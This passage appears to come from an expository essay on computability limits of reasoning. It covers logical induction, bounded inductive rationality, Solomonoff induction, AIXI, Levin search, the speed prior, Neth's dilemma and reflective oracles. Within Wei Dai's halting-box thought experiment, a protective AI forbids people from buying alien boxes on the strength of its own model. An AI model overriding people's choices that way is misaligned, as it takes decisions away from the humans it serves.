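The difficulty depends on unlimited precision. An agent that reads only the first million digits of $X$ can calculate the right probability by running program 5 for about a million steps, and it learns exactly what a timeout of that length would reveal about $C$. Ackerman, Freer and Roy also showed that conditioning becomes computable when well-behaved random noise blurs the evidence. Their theorem rules out a universal method for conditioning, but it does not affect most practical cases, because real measurements are noisy and have finitely many digits.

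### Opinions that come before proof

Since no computable assignment is coherent, an agent might settle for probabilities that become coherent in the limit. Abram Demski described an algorithm for this in 2012. *Inductive Coherence* argues that this requirement is too weak. Suppose a slow program will print either 0 or 1, and an agent needs probabilities for the two outcomes because it has no time to let the program finish. The agent could give 100% to both outcomes until the program finishes, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit.

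We might also want an agent's belief that a program never halts to approach certainty as the agent watches the program run, if it does in fact run forever. Garrabrant and colleagues call a general version of this property Gaifman inductivity, and they note that no computable method can have it and also converge to coherent beliefs. A reasoner with both properties would end up certain of every true statement that a particular program never halts, and of everything that follows from these statements. Repeating the separation proof for programs that can look up correct answers about halting shows that no computable method converges to such beliefs.

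Logical induction gives up Gaifman inductivity and asks for more before the limit. Its central idea is to weaken the Dutch book argument by restricting the bookmaker:

1. Each day, a slow and reliable process of deduction adds theorems to a list. On day $n$, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.
2. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for a share in every statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents expresses a degree of belief of 0.3. Anyone can buy or sell at that price.
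3. A trader is a program that is given the day's number and the history of prices, and decides what to buy and sell. It counts as efficient if the time it needs on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never turns a large purchase into a large sale.
4. To value a trader's holdings, consider every way of marking statements true or false that agrees with the list so far and with the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit.
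5. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits them.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the statement joins the list on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day never has more than $50 at risk, and after day 100 he earns 50 cents every day. His gains grow without limit, so these prices break the rule. But a trader who wins 60 cents because he knows the factors of 221 has not exploited the market, since his gain is limited.

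A trader can also profit from statements that deduction never settles. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. If a share in A costs 20 cents and one in B costs 30 cents, ten of each cost $5. Once "A or B" is on the list of proved statements, the twenty shares are worth at least $10 under every assignment of true and false consistent with the list. A reasoner that repeatedly offered such prices would be exploitable, even though neither share ever pays out.

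### How the algorithm sets its prices

Prices that no trader can exploit exist even though traders react to the prices, as long as their orders vary continuously with the prices. Consider the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". It is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false at 50 cents or above, so they should sell. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. But if a trader buys at 49 cents and sells at 51, and his orders vary continuously, he must do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to many statements at once.

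On day $n$, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues works roughly like this:

1. It takes traders from a list that includes all the efficient ones, adding more each day.
2. It scales down each trader's orders where necessary to keep the trader within a fixed budget.
3. It adds up the orders, with suitable weights, to form one combined trader.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars that day, whichever statements turn out to be true.

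Over all days, the combined trader can gain at most $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$ dollar. The weights and budgets ensure that if any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader would too. Because its gains are bounded, the combined trader can't exploit the prices, so no efficient trader can.

Many properties follow from this one rule. For example, suppose a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input, so there are three possible statements about its output on input $n$. If the prices of these statements on day $n$ kept adding up to $1.20, a trader could sell one share in each for $1.20 and later owe exactly $1. The three prices must therefore eventually add up to about $1, even while nobody knows the output. This rules out the agent that gave 100% to incompatible outcomes.

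### A bet on a remote digit of pi

Let the statement for day $n$ be that the decimal digit of π at position $10^n$ is a 7. This statement is quick to write down, but calculating the digit by any known method takes far longer than an efficient trader has.

Suppose that on infinitely many of these days the price is 15 cents, while a share in "not a 7" costs 85 cents. A trader starts with $1. When she sees these prices she puts a third of her money into "not a 7", and she does not bet again until deduction has settled the digit. If it is not a 7, her money grows by a factor of 18/17. If it is a 7, she keeps two thirds. If 100 of her first 1,000 digits are 7s, her dollar is multiplied by

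$$\left(\tfrac{18}{17}\right)^{900}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{100} \approx 54{,}000 .$$

She never risks more than her first dollar, and her winnings have no limit. So the price cannot keep returning to 15 cents. If it kept returning to 5 cents, buying shares in "7" would be profitable in the same way. The price on day $n$ must therefore approach 10 cents. When deduction later reaches that digit, its price moves to $1 or zero.

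The 10% figure assumes that no efficient rule, even one that uses the prices, can pick out positions in π where 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 10 cents under this assumption. Mathematicians believe the assumption is true, but they have not proved even that a tenth of all π's digits are 7s. If such a rule existed, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to follow the rule.

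### What happens to halting questions

The halting results concern lists of programs that an efficient program can write out. The listed programs may run for any length of time, or forever. In the table, $f$ is any computable function, however fast it grows.

| Programs | Statement | Price |
|---|---|---|
| All of them halt | "Program $n$ halts" | On day $n$, tends to $1 |
| All of them provably never halt | "Program $n$ halts" | On day $n$, tends to 0 |
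| None of them halts, with or without proof | "Program $n$ halts within $f(n)$ steps" | On day $n$, tends to 0 |
| One program that never halts, without proof | "This program halts" | Settles at a value above 0 |

The first result follows from a simple strategy. Whenever the price of "program $n$ halts" is below 99 cents on day $n$, a trader buys a share and waits for the program to halt, which proves the statement. Then he looks for the next such price. He gains at least a cent each time and never has more than $1 at risk, so the price can be below 99 cents on only finitely many days. The same reasoning works for any margin smaller than a cent.

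Logical induction clearly improves on a timeout, which is wrong about every program that counts past the time limit and then halts. Given a list of such programs in order, a logical inductor comes to assign a high probability to their halting long before it could run them to completion.

Programs that consult the inductor are a harder test. Let $d_n$ be a program that calculates the inductor's price on day $n$ for "$d_n$ halts", stops if the price is below 50 cents, and otherwise loops forever. A confident price would be wrong in either direction. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these statements approach 50 cents, so closely that efficient traders can't exploit whether a price is above or below it. So for large $n$ the inductor is not confidently wrong about whether $d_n$ halts, although it does no better than random guessing.

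The third and fourth rows of the table differ for programs that never halt but can't be proved not to. The inductor comes to assign a high probability to such a program not halting within any number of steps given by a computable function, but its probability that the program never halts does not approach 1. This is because the price of a statement can't approach zero unless the axioms refute it, or approach $1 unless they prove it. If the price of a statement that the axioms can't refute approached zero, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 50 cents, then 25 cents on another when it fell below 25, and so on. She would spend at most $1 but could collect any number of shares, each of which might still be worth $1. The mirror image of this argument covers prices approaching $1.

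The belief in an independent statement therefore converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that this limit is at least $C \cdot 2^{-k}$, where $C$ is a fixed positive constant and $k$ is the length of the shortest description of the statement in a standard programming language, so simpler statements have a higher lower bound. But these bounds still allow almost any value between 0 and 1. If the axioms can't settle whether Antihydra halts, the final belief that it does could be 3% or 60%. The bounds don't require it to be close to the tiny probability that the random-walk model gives.

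A degree of belief in an independent statement also can't be checked against a record of successes. The theorems on calibration cover only statements that the axioms prove or refute. If the inductor prices infinitely many of these near 80 cents, and the share of them that are true converges, it converges to a value near 80%. No market ever pays out on an independent statement, so no trader can build a record of profits from the inductor's errors about it.

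### Is this enough for an agent?

Under these guarantees, prices on day $n$ approach the right value as $n$ grows, but the definition sets no limit on how large $n$ must be for the price to be close. For individual statements, we can prove that no computable limit exists. Suppose a program could compute, for every statement, a day from which the price stays within 0.1 of its final value. The prices on those days would form a computable assignment that gives every theorem at least 90% and every refutable statement at most 10%, but the separation proof shows that no such assignment exists.

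A related theorem shows that a sequence of prices is still a logical inductor if someone sets every price to zero on day 23, or ruins the prices on any finite number of days, such as the first $10^{100}$. Kelly's case for methods that are right in the limit had the same weakness. Logical induction does require more than eventual correctness, because the price on day $n$ of that day's statement must approach the right value as $n$ grows, even though the statement may be far too hard to prove by then. But an agent can't tell from the definition whether the prices are good yet.

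The calculation is also necessarily slow, however well it is programmed. If the inductor could calculate its prices in the time that efficient traders have, one of them could do the same calculation, find out in advance whether "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents" is true, and gain at least 50 cents on each such bet. So a logical inductor must take longer than any efficient trader. Its designers could make it faster by counting fewer traders as efficient, for example only those whose time grows no faster than $n^2$, but it would then miss more patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

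The theorems about day $n$ allow any error on any finite number of statements, so they don't limit the error on a single question, such as whether an odd perfect number exists. For that question, logical induction guarantees only that the price will converge, to 1 if the axioms prove the statement and to 0 if they refute it. An agent could also place the question in a sequence of similar ones, but it would have many sequences to choose from.

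A reasoner can judge well and still have a poor record, even over a long sequence of statements. Garrabrant and colleagues describe clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on statements, where every statement in a cluster is true if a certain remote digit of π is even. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give each statement 50%. If the digit for the tenth cluster is even, a billion statements in a row turn out true, and the reasoner's record looks very poor although it made no mistake. The guarantees are stronger when an efficient program can work out each result before the inductor has to make the next prediction. In that case, the inductor's average error tends to zero.

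In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede most of these drawbacks. They add that the inductor can't direct its computation to the question on which a decision depends. They reply that engineers will find it easier to build reliable reasoners if they can relate practical shortcuts to an ideal method whose behaviour they understand. This seems a reasonable defence of the theory. Logical induction shows that computable beliefs can respect logical patterns well ahead of proof, which neither Good nor Hacking had shown, but it doesn't show that the belief an agent holds today is a good one.

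A better reply is available for agents that care only about a limited period. For a scheduler that needs a result within a billion steps, the relevant question is whether a program halts by then, not whether it ever halts. The third row of the table applies to such questions, but the lack of a date remains even for them.

### Learning which bets to take

An agent's beliefs matter because it acts on them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) begins with a choice between an option that pays the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and one that pays 0.6 for certain. The only course Bayesian decision theory recommends is to calculate the digit and choose accordingly. Anyone who can't calculate it would sensibly take the 0.6, and Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that recommends this.

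Their agent faces one choice after another. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward and then sees the reward of the option it picked. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are rules that recommend an option and promise a reward. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further below the total promised.

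Suppose that in round $t$ the agent can take either the binary digit of π at position $2^t$ or a known amount $x_t$. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly $x_t$. Following it always yields the promised amount, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, 1,000 tests yield about 500, against a promised 490. The agent can't go on rejecting this hypothesis either, or similar ones that promise 0.499 or 0.4999. The agent may reject a hypothesis that promises 0.9 from the digit, because the same 1,000 tests would fall well short of the promised 900.

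In the long run, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least as high as the larger of 0.5 and $x_t$. Because it is not allowed to overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only if, in all but a vanishing share of rounds, it takes the digit when $x_t$ is below 0.5 and the known amount when $x_t$ is above 0.5, so it would learn to take the 0.6.

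The same conditions also settle a choice that leads to a contradiction if the agent is logically omniscient. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's own program picks the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything, including its own choice, would always prefer the option it was not going to pick. The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues finds that the second option gives 0 whenever it is chosen, and learns to take the first option and expect 0.5. Agents with limited computing power can meet the two conditions, as long as the hypotheses on their list are also limited.

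This theory addresses the criticism that logical induction gives no guidance on decisions, but Oesterheld and colleagues concede the criticism for single cases. They state that no theory could determine in practice what odds people should accept on Goldbach's conjecture, or how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. Their agent has to learn to bet sensibly on π, but need not do so from the start.

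Learning of this kind requires bets that are eventually settled and mistakes that the agent survives. An agent can learn how often a given kind of program halts within a million steps, because every such bet is settled after a million steps. A bet that a program never halts may never be settled unless somebody finds a proof. The agent must also act on doubtful hypotheses repeatedly to test them, and under the theory it maximises only the reward of its present choice, regardless of the consequences for later ones. This does little harm when the agent bets a fraction of a dollar on a digit of π. It is unsuitable for finding out whether a control program can enter a dangerous state, because the agent may not survive a single failed test.

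## Approximating an uncomputable ideal of prediction

Logical induction assigns degrees of belief to mathematical statements. An agent also has to predict what it will observe next, and there is an ideal method for this that no program can carry out. Some researchers treat it as a gold standard that real systems approach as they get more computing power. But any approximation has to stop the calculation at some point, and it may then lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

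### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, published the method in 1964. We encode the agent's observations as a sequence of 0s and 1s and choose a universal machine, which can run any program. A program of $k$ bits gets the weight $2^{-k}$, the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The weight of an observed sequence $x$ is

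$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x\ldots} 2^{-|p|} ,$$

where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with $x$, and $|p|$ is the length of $p$. (The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one.) The predicted probability that the next bit is a 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$, the share of the weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101 and only three programs fit it, with lengths of 20, 23 and 24 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 16 : 2 : 1. If the shortest program continues with 0 and the other two with 1, the method gives 0 a probability of 16/19, or 84%. If a 0 then appears, the method permanently discards the two longer programs.

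In a computable world, the method makes few mistakes. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the whole sequence, and a mistake means that the method gave the bit that appears a probability of at most one half. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the program's own weight of $2^{-100}$, so the method makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

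The guarantee extends to worlds that involve chance, provided that a program can calculate the probabilities. Solomonoff's central result, as Hutter and Muchnik (2007) state it, is that the predictions then converge rapidly to the true probabilities, with probability 1. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), if a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most $E + O(\sqrt{E})$. For example, someone who knows that a coin lands heads one time in three will always guess tails, and will be wrong about a million times in three million tosses. Solomonoff induction adds at most some multiple of a thousand errors, and the multiple depends on the length of the program needed to describe the coin.

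### AIXI

Marcus Hutter extended the method to agents in 2000. His agent, AIXI, considers programs that take its actions as input and print observations and rewards. It keeps the programs that fit its experience so far, weights them by length, finds the plan with the highest average reward across them, and takes the first step of that plan. It repeats the calculation after each observation. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a variant that predicts the future reward of each action without predicting the observations in between.

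AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, but other agents do better in particular environments (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). AIXI can even do badly forever because, as Leike and Hutter note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), it explores too little to overcome the bias of its starting weights. If those weights make AIXI almost certain that opening a door will end all reward, it never opens the door and so never learns otherwise.

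### Why no program can calculate the weights

We can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ whenever a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. The total never falls and converges to $M(x)$. But a program that is still running may yet print $x$, and whether it will is a halting question.

No program can calculate the predictions as precisely as we like. Suppose one could. We could then use it to write a second program that, at each step, prints a bit whose predicted probability is at most 60%. Such a bit always exists, and a rough calculation is enough to find it. The weight of the first $t$ bits printed is then at most $0.6^t$, which shrinks towards zero. But if the second program is $k$ bits long, the weight can never fall below $2^{-k}$, because that program prints the sequence. This contradiction means that the first program cannot exist.

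In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) traces this argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. It applies to every computable predictor, so for each one there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict.

### How far out of reach

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks uncomputable quantities by how much help a program would need to compute them. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers every question about whether a program halts. A program with one could calculate anything that is computable in the limit. For quantities one level up, it would need an oracle that answers halting questions about machines that have halting oracles themselves. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) discusses this subject.

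Leike and Hutter's two papers classify different versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI by how uncomputable they are. Some of the lower bounds, including those for AIXI, hold for particular universal machines.

| What the agent calculates | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The weight of a sequence | Can be approached from below |
| The prediction of the next bit | Computable in the limit |
| The same prediction, using only programs that print forever | One level higher |
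| AIXI's best action, original definition | At least as hard as whether a program prints infinitely many digits |
| AIXI's best action, revised definition | At most one level above computable in the limit |
| An action almost as good as the best, revised definition | Computable in the limit |

A prediction is harder to approximate than a weight because it is the ratio of two weights. The estimates of both weights rise as the calculation continues, but their ratio can rise or fall, so a later estimate of the prediction may be worse than an earlier one.

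Some programs print $x$ and then nothing more, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1. Leaving these programs out would require knowing which programs print infinitely many bits, which no method can determine even in the limit. Normalising, or rescaling the two probabilities so that they add up to 1, avoids this difficulty.

If two actions are exactly equally good, AIXI's estimates of which is better may keep changing, so the agent has to accept a nearly optimal action. A second problem is that the original definition of an action's value counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing observations, which again raises the question of infinite output. Leike and Hutter remove this problem by defining the value one step at a time.

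Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal of a perfect agent must at least be computable in the limit, since otherwise no ordinary program could approximate it and it would be useless as a guide to practical research. This is a reasonable minimum, but as they acknowledge, we do not know how long such a program has to run before its answer is close to the right one. An agent that has to predict the next bit now needs a rule for when to stop. The agent can follow the rule only if a program can, and Sterkenburg points out that the result is then a computable predictor, which some computable sequence defeats.

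### Levin search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a method for solving problems whose solutions are easy to check. In phase $i$, the method runs every program of length $l \le i$ for $2^{i-l}$ steps and checks whatever it prints. Each additional bit of length halves the number of steps a program gets, and each new phase doubles it.

Suppose that some program of $l$ bits prints a solution within $t$ steps, including the time for checking it. If programs are coded so that none is the beginning of another, phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps in total. The program gets its $t$ steps in the first phase for which $2^{i-l}$ is at least $t$. Adding up the phases until then, and ignoring the overhead of switching between programs, the search takes at most

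$$4 \cdot 2^{l} \cdot t$$

steps. If a 20-bit program can solve a maze in 1,000 steps, Levin search solves it in about four billion. The factor $4 \cdot 2^l$ does not grow with the maze, so Levin search is as fast as the best program for the task, apart from a fixed factor. However, for a program of 100 bits the factor is about $5 \times 10^{30}$.

The search needs a way to recognise success. An agent can check a plan by following it in a model of its world, but if no plan exists, the search never stops. If the agent stops after phase 40 without finding a plan, it has proved only that no 20-bit program finds one within about a million steps, no 30-bit program finds one within 1,024 steps, and so on, so a plan may still exist.

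An agent can also use Levin search to look for a proof that no plan exists, because a program can check proofs. This sometimes produces a definite "no". But some true claims of this kind cannot be proved from the agent's axioms, however efficient the search is.

### Two bounded versions of the ideal

Hutter's bounded agent, AIXI*tl*, relies on programs whose reward estimates it cannot check by trial. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps to choose an action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. Before it acts, AIXI*tl* searches all proofs up to a certain length for any showing that a program's estimate never exceeds the reward expected under AIXI's own weights. In each round, it then runs all the programs with such a proof and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate.

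By AIXI's standard, this agent does at least as well as any program that is within the limits and has such a proof for its promises. But each round takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, and the agent ignores a program with correct promises if no short proof shows that they are correct. The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues don't need proofs because they test promises by acting on them, but they have to survive the results of those actions.

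Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, introduced in 2002, changes the weights so that stopping early is justified. It uses the phases of Levin search, and gives $x$ the weight

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \text{ prints } x\ldots \text{ in phase } i} 2^{-|p|} .$$

A program that takes twice as long succeeds one phase later, which halves its contribution. All the phases after phase $i$ together contribute at most $2^{-i}$, so stopping after phase 30 gives $S(x)$ to within a billionth. This bound makes the predictions computable.

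The timeout works here because, under the speed prior, slow programs are unlikely to have produced the data. Calude and Stay's distributions over halting times made a timeout correct by assumption in the same way. Putnam's argument also applies to the speed prior, so some program prints a sequence that the prior never learns to predict. That program can calculate the prior's predictions and contradict them, but this takes a very long time, so the prior gives the program little weight. An agent that relies on the speed prior is betting that no such program generates its data.

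### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders of the ideal answer two well-known objections with replies that do not fit together. The argument runs as follows:

1. Solomonoff induction depends on the choice of universal machine. After ten 0s, most people expect another 0. But on some machines "ten 0s and then only 1s" has a shorter program than "only 0s", and the method may then predict a 1.
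2. Defenders reply that this choice stops mattering as data accumulate. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a program of fixed length, so each version of the prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the weight that another version gives it. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, their predictions then almost surely converge.
3. No version of the prior is computable, so no person or machine can use it.
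4. Defenders reply that we can use a computable approximation, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time.
5. An approximation that guides decisions must itself be a computable assignment of probabilities.
6. By Putnam's argument, every such assignment gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
7. One approximation can give a positive probability to a sequence to which another gives zero. The theorem about convergence then no longer applies. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that the first approximation must in that case give a positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they see the same data.
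8. Defenders therefore have to give up either the guarantee that everyone's predictions converge or the claim that the ideal can guide real reasoners.

A simple example shows how disagreement can last. Predictor A treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin. Predictor B assigns a probability of one half to "only 0s forever" and one half to A's fair-coin hypothesis. After twenty 0s, B gives another 0 a probability of more than 99.9999%, while A still gives it 50%. If the 0s continue forever, B's probability keeps rising toward 100% and A's stays at 50%.

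Neth discusses the reply that the uncomputable prior is the agent's real opinion and the approximation is only a tool for reporting it. This would avoid the problem, but it seems doubtful that a physical agent can hold an opinion that no computation could represent.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction could also agree to admit only approximations that assign probability zero to the same sequences. These approximations would converge, but only because they all rule out the same computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff induction was supposed to make no such assumptions. Subjective Bayesians can accept such a restriction because they think a prior always expresses an agent's own assumptions, and Neth says the argument raises no new problem for them.

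An agent might instead keep raising its time limit so that it never relies permanently on any one approximation. But if a program determines when the limit rises, that program and the approximations together form a single computable predictor, which also fails on some computable sequence.

Sterkenburg agrees with Neth's observation and adds that the advice to approximate the ideal is nearly empty. For any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and time limits that make that predictor count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. He thinks it is more useful to ask which assumptions a learning method makes and what kind of data they suit.

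Neth's argument succeeds against anyone who wants both guarantees, but it doesn't show that approximations predict badly in practice. Each sequence in Putnam's argument is constructed to contradict a particular predictor at every step, much as some programs run longer than a particular timeout. An opponent might produce such a sequence, but there is no obvious reason to expect the weather to do so.

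The choice of machine is a more immediate problem, and it affects even the uncomputable ideal. If one machine needs 1,000 more bits than another to describe a sequence, its guarantee allows 1,000 more mistakes. The convergence theorem does not establish when the mistakes will end. If an agent has to act after a few dozen observations, its predictions therefore depend largely on the machine its designers chose.

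### A box that answers halting questions

Solomonoff's guarantee assumes that a program could produce the agent's observations, or calculate their probabilities. In a mailing-list message, *is induction unformalizable?*, Wei Dai (2005) imagines a world where this assumption is false. Aliens offer to sell black boxes that answer one halting question an hour, and supply a free sample. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find no mistake. But an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids people from buying the boxes. It considers only computable worlds, so it gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero and attributes the sample's correct answers to chance.

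Dai thinks that enough evidence would convince people to believe in the box, so this account of induction must be missing something. The problem recurs when more hypotheses are added. An AI that also considered worlds produced by computers with halting boxes could believe in the aliens' box, but not in a box that answers halting questions about those computers. Dai had earlier proposed weighting worlds by the length of their shortest description in set theory. He found that this still gives zero weight to a device that can decide every statement of set theory, although such a device seems very unlikely but not impossible.

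Because halting is semidecidable, the scientists can check only some of the box's answers. Running a program for long enough will confirm a correct "halts" or expose a wrong "never halts". Only a proof can confirm a correct "never halts", and some of these answers can't be proved from the scientists' axioms.

Clever questions let the scientists check only part of what the box tells them. To find out how many of 1,000 programs halt, they can ask whether a program that runs all of them and stops once 500 have halted will itself halt. Depending on the answer, they then ask about 250 or 750, and keep halving the range until they have the exact number, which takes ten questions. They can then run the 1,000 programs until that many have halted, and infer that the rest never will. Each halt they see confirms part of the box's answer, but they still have to rely on the box for the claim that no more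 will follow.

A finite record also cannot prove that the box is genuine. The box answers about 877,000 questions in a century, and a computable device could give the same answers from a stored list. The AI is therefore right that someone can accept the evidence without believing that the world is uncomputable.

### Does the reasoner need to believe in the box?

A reasoner that uses Solomonoff induction would not dismiss the box's record as chance in the way the story suggests. Sterkenburg proves a guarantee that holds for every sequence of observations, whether or not a program can produce it. He measures loss in bits. A predictor loses one bit when it gives a probability of 1/2 to what actually happens, two bits when it gives 1/4, and so on. If a computable predictor has weight $w$ in a mixture of predictors, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that predictor's total loss by more than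 $\log_2 (1/w)$. For a weight of $2^{-500}$, this is 500 bits, however long the sequence is.

Suppose a scientist trusts the box. She cannot calculate its answers in advance. But once it has answered, she expects that nobody will see a program halt if the box labeled it non-halting, and that most checks on its other answers will succeed. A program can make the same predictions from the box's answers, so the mixture includes her method. If the method keeps succeeding, the mixture will eventually predict about as well as she does overall. It can also learn that other boxes pass the same tests, which is much of what a buyer wants to know.

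This reply has a weakness, because the guarantee limits only the total loss. A reasoner can stay within that limit and still repeatedly misjudge one kind of observation, if it does better on others. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) cite a theorem about sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it. For some uncomputable sequences of this kind, the original form of Solomonoff induction does not converge to certainty about the copied bits, though a person would soon notice the pattern.

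The original method fails here because it keeps giving weight to programs that stop printing, and so to the possibility that the sequence is about to end. Normalising fixes this by making the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1, so that the predicted probability of a correct copy approaches 1. A normalised reasoner that watched two of the aliens' boxes answer the same questions would learn to predict the second box's answers from the first's. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to patterns with an element of chance.

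Another weakness is that the guarantee covers only rivals whose predictions a program can calculate from the same observations. Whether the lower bound on $M(x)$ ever rises above a given value, such as 3/8, is a halting question, so someone with a private halting box can calculate the weights as precisely as she likes, halving the uncertainty with each question. She could then produce a sequence that contradicts Solomonoff induction at every step. The reasoner would never learn to predict this sequence, but another person with a halting box could.

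So Dai's objection still holds in a narrower form. An agent that only needs to predict its observations doesn't need to believe that the box is always right, as long as it sees the same answers as its rivals. The belief matters more to someone who wants to know whether a program never halts. Solomonoff induction can predict that nobody will see the program halt, but it includes no hypothesis in which the box is right about every program.

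### Uncomputable materials

Physicists have found undecidable problems in their models of matter. A material has a spectral gap if lifting it out of its lowest energy state takes at least some fixed amount of energy, however large the sample. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that, for particles on a flat grid that interact only with their neighbours, no program can determine for every description of the interactions whether the material has a gap. This is because the interactions can encode a program so that the gap depends on whether that program halts.

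The theorem concerns grids of unlimited size. For a finite sample, a computer can in principle calculate the energies to any precision. But a material can appear to have no gap in every sample up to some enormous size and show one in all larger samples, or the reverse, and no formula gives a size for every material beyond which its behaviour stays the same. Experimenters who extrapolate from finite samples need a further reason to think that larger samples would behave the same way, just as an agent whose timeout has expired needs a further reason to think that the program won't halt later. Experimenters also can't use such a material as a halting box, because they can measure only finite samples with limited precision.

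### Agents inside their world

A world that contains AIXI is uncomputable, because no program can calculate what AIXI will do. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis that fully describes such a world. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating her. AIXI likewise assumes that nothing in its environment can change how it chooses. It also cannot consider that another agent might be an AIXI agent.

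The simplest remedy is to let the agent predict its actions and observations together, as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter apply the theorem about copied bits to this agent. In a world that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the next reward, the agent can fail to learn the rule if its actions follow certain uncomputable sequences. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose such actions. If its probabilities are normalised, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes.

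Other researchers use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult it. Suppose a program asks the oracle which bit it is about to print, then prints the other one. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random, and the program prints each bit half the time. A logical inductor deals similarly with programs that do the opposite of what its prices predict, by keeping those prices near 50 cents.

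*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents that have to predict one another. It constructs a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who expect their opponents to choose from this class. Each player can therefore give a positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Game theorists call this a grain of truth, and earlier work had achieved it only for small classes.

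The players do not need to know the rules of the game at the start. Each player can pick a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, act on it for a while, and then pick again, a method called Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues prove that play then approaches a state in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own strategy. The strategies are computable in the limit.

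In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so standard game theory recommends betrayal. But both players do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the agent plays against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

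Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, because it can model itself and because a program can approximate its choices in the limit. They also call the theory's continued assumption of unlimited computation a serious limitation. The oracle lets an agent predict itself without contradiction, but it does not determine when the agent should stop calculating. If a program decides when to stop, the agent again relies on a computable predictor, which will fail on some computable sequence.

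## Whether a reasoner can be both infallible and as capable as people

Every computable predictor fails on some sequence, and every halting checker that always answers is sometimes wrong. Turing did not hold such errors against machines. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, he concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (Today in Science History, *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). According to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, he asked for "fair play" for the machine and wanted a machine that could learn from experience.

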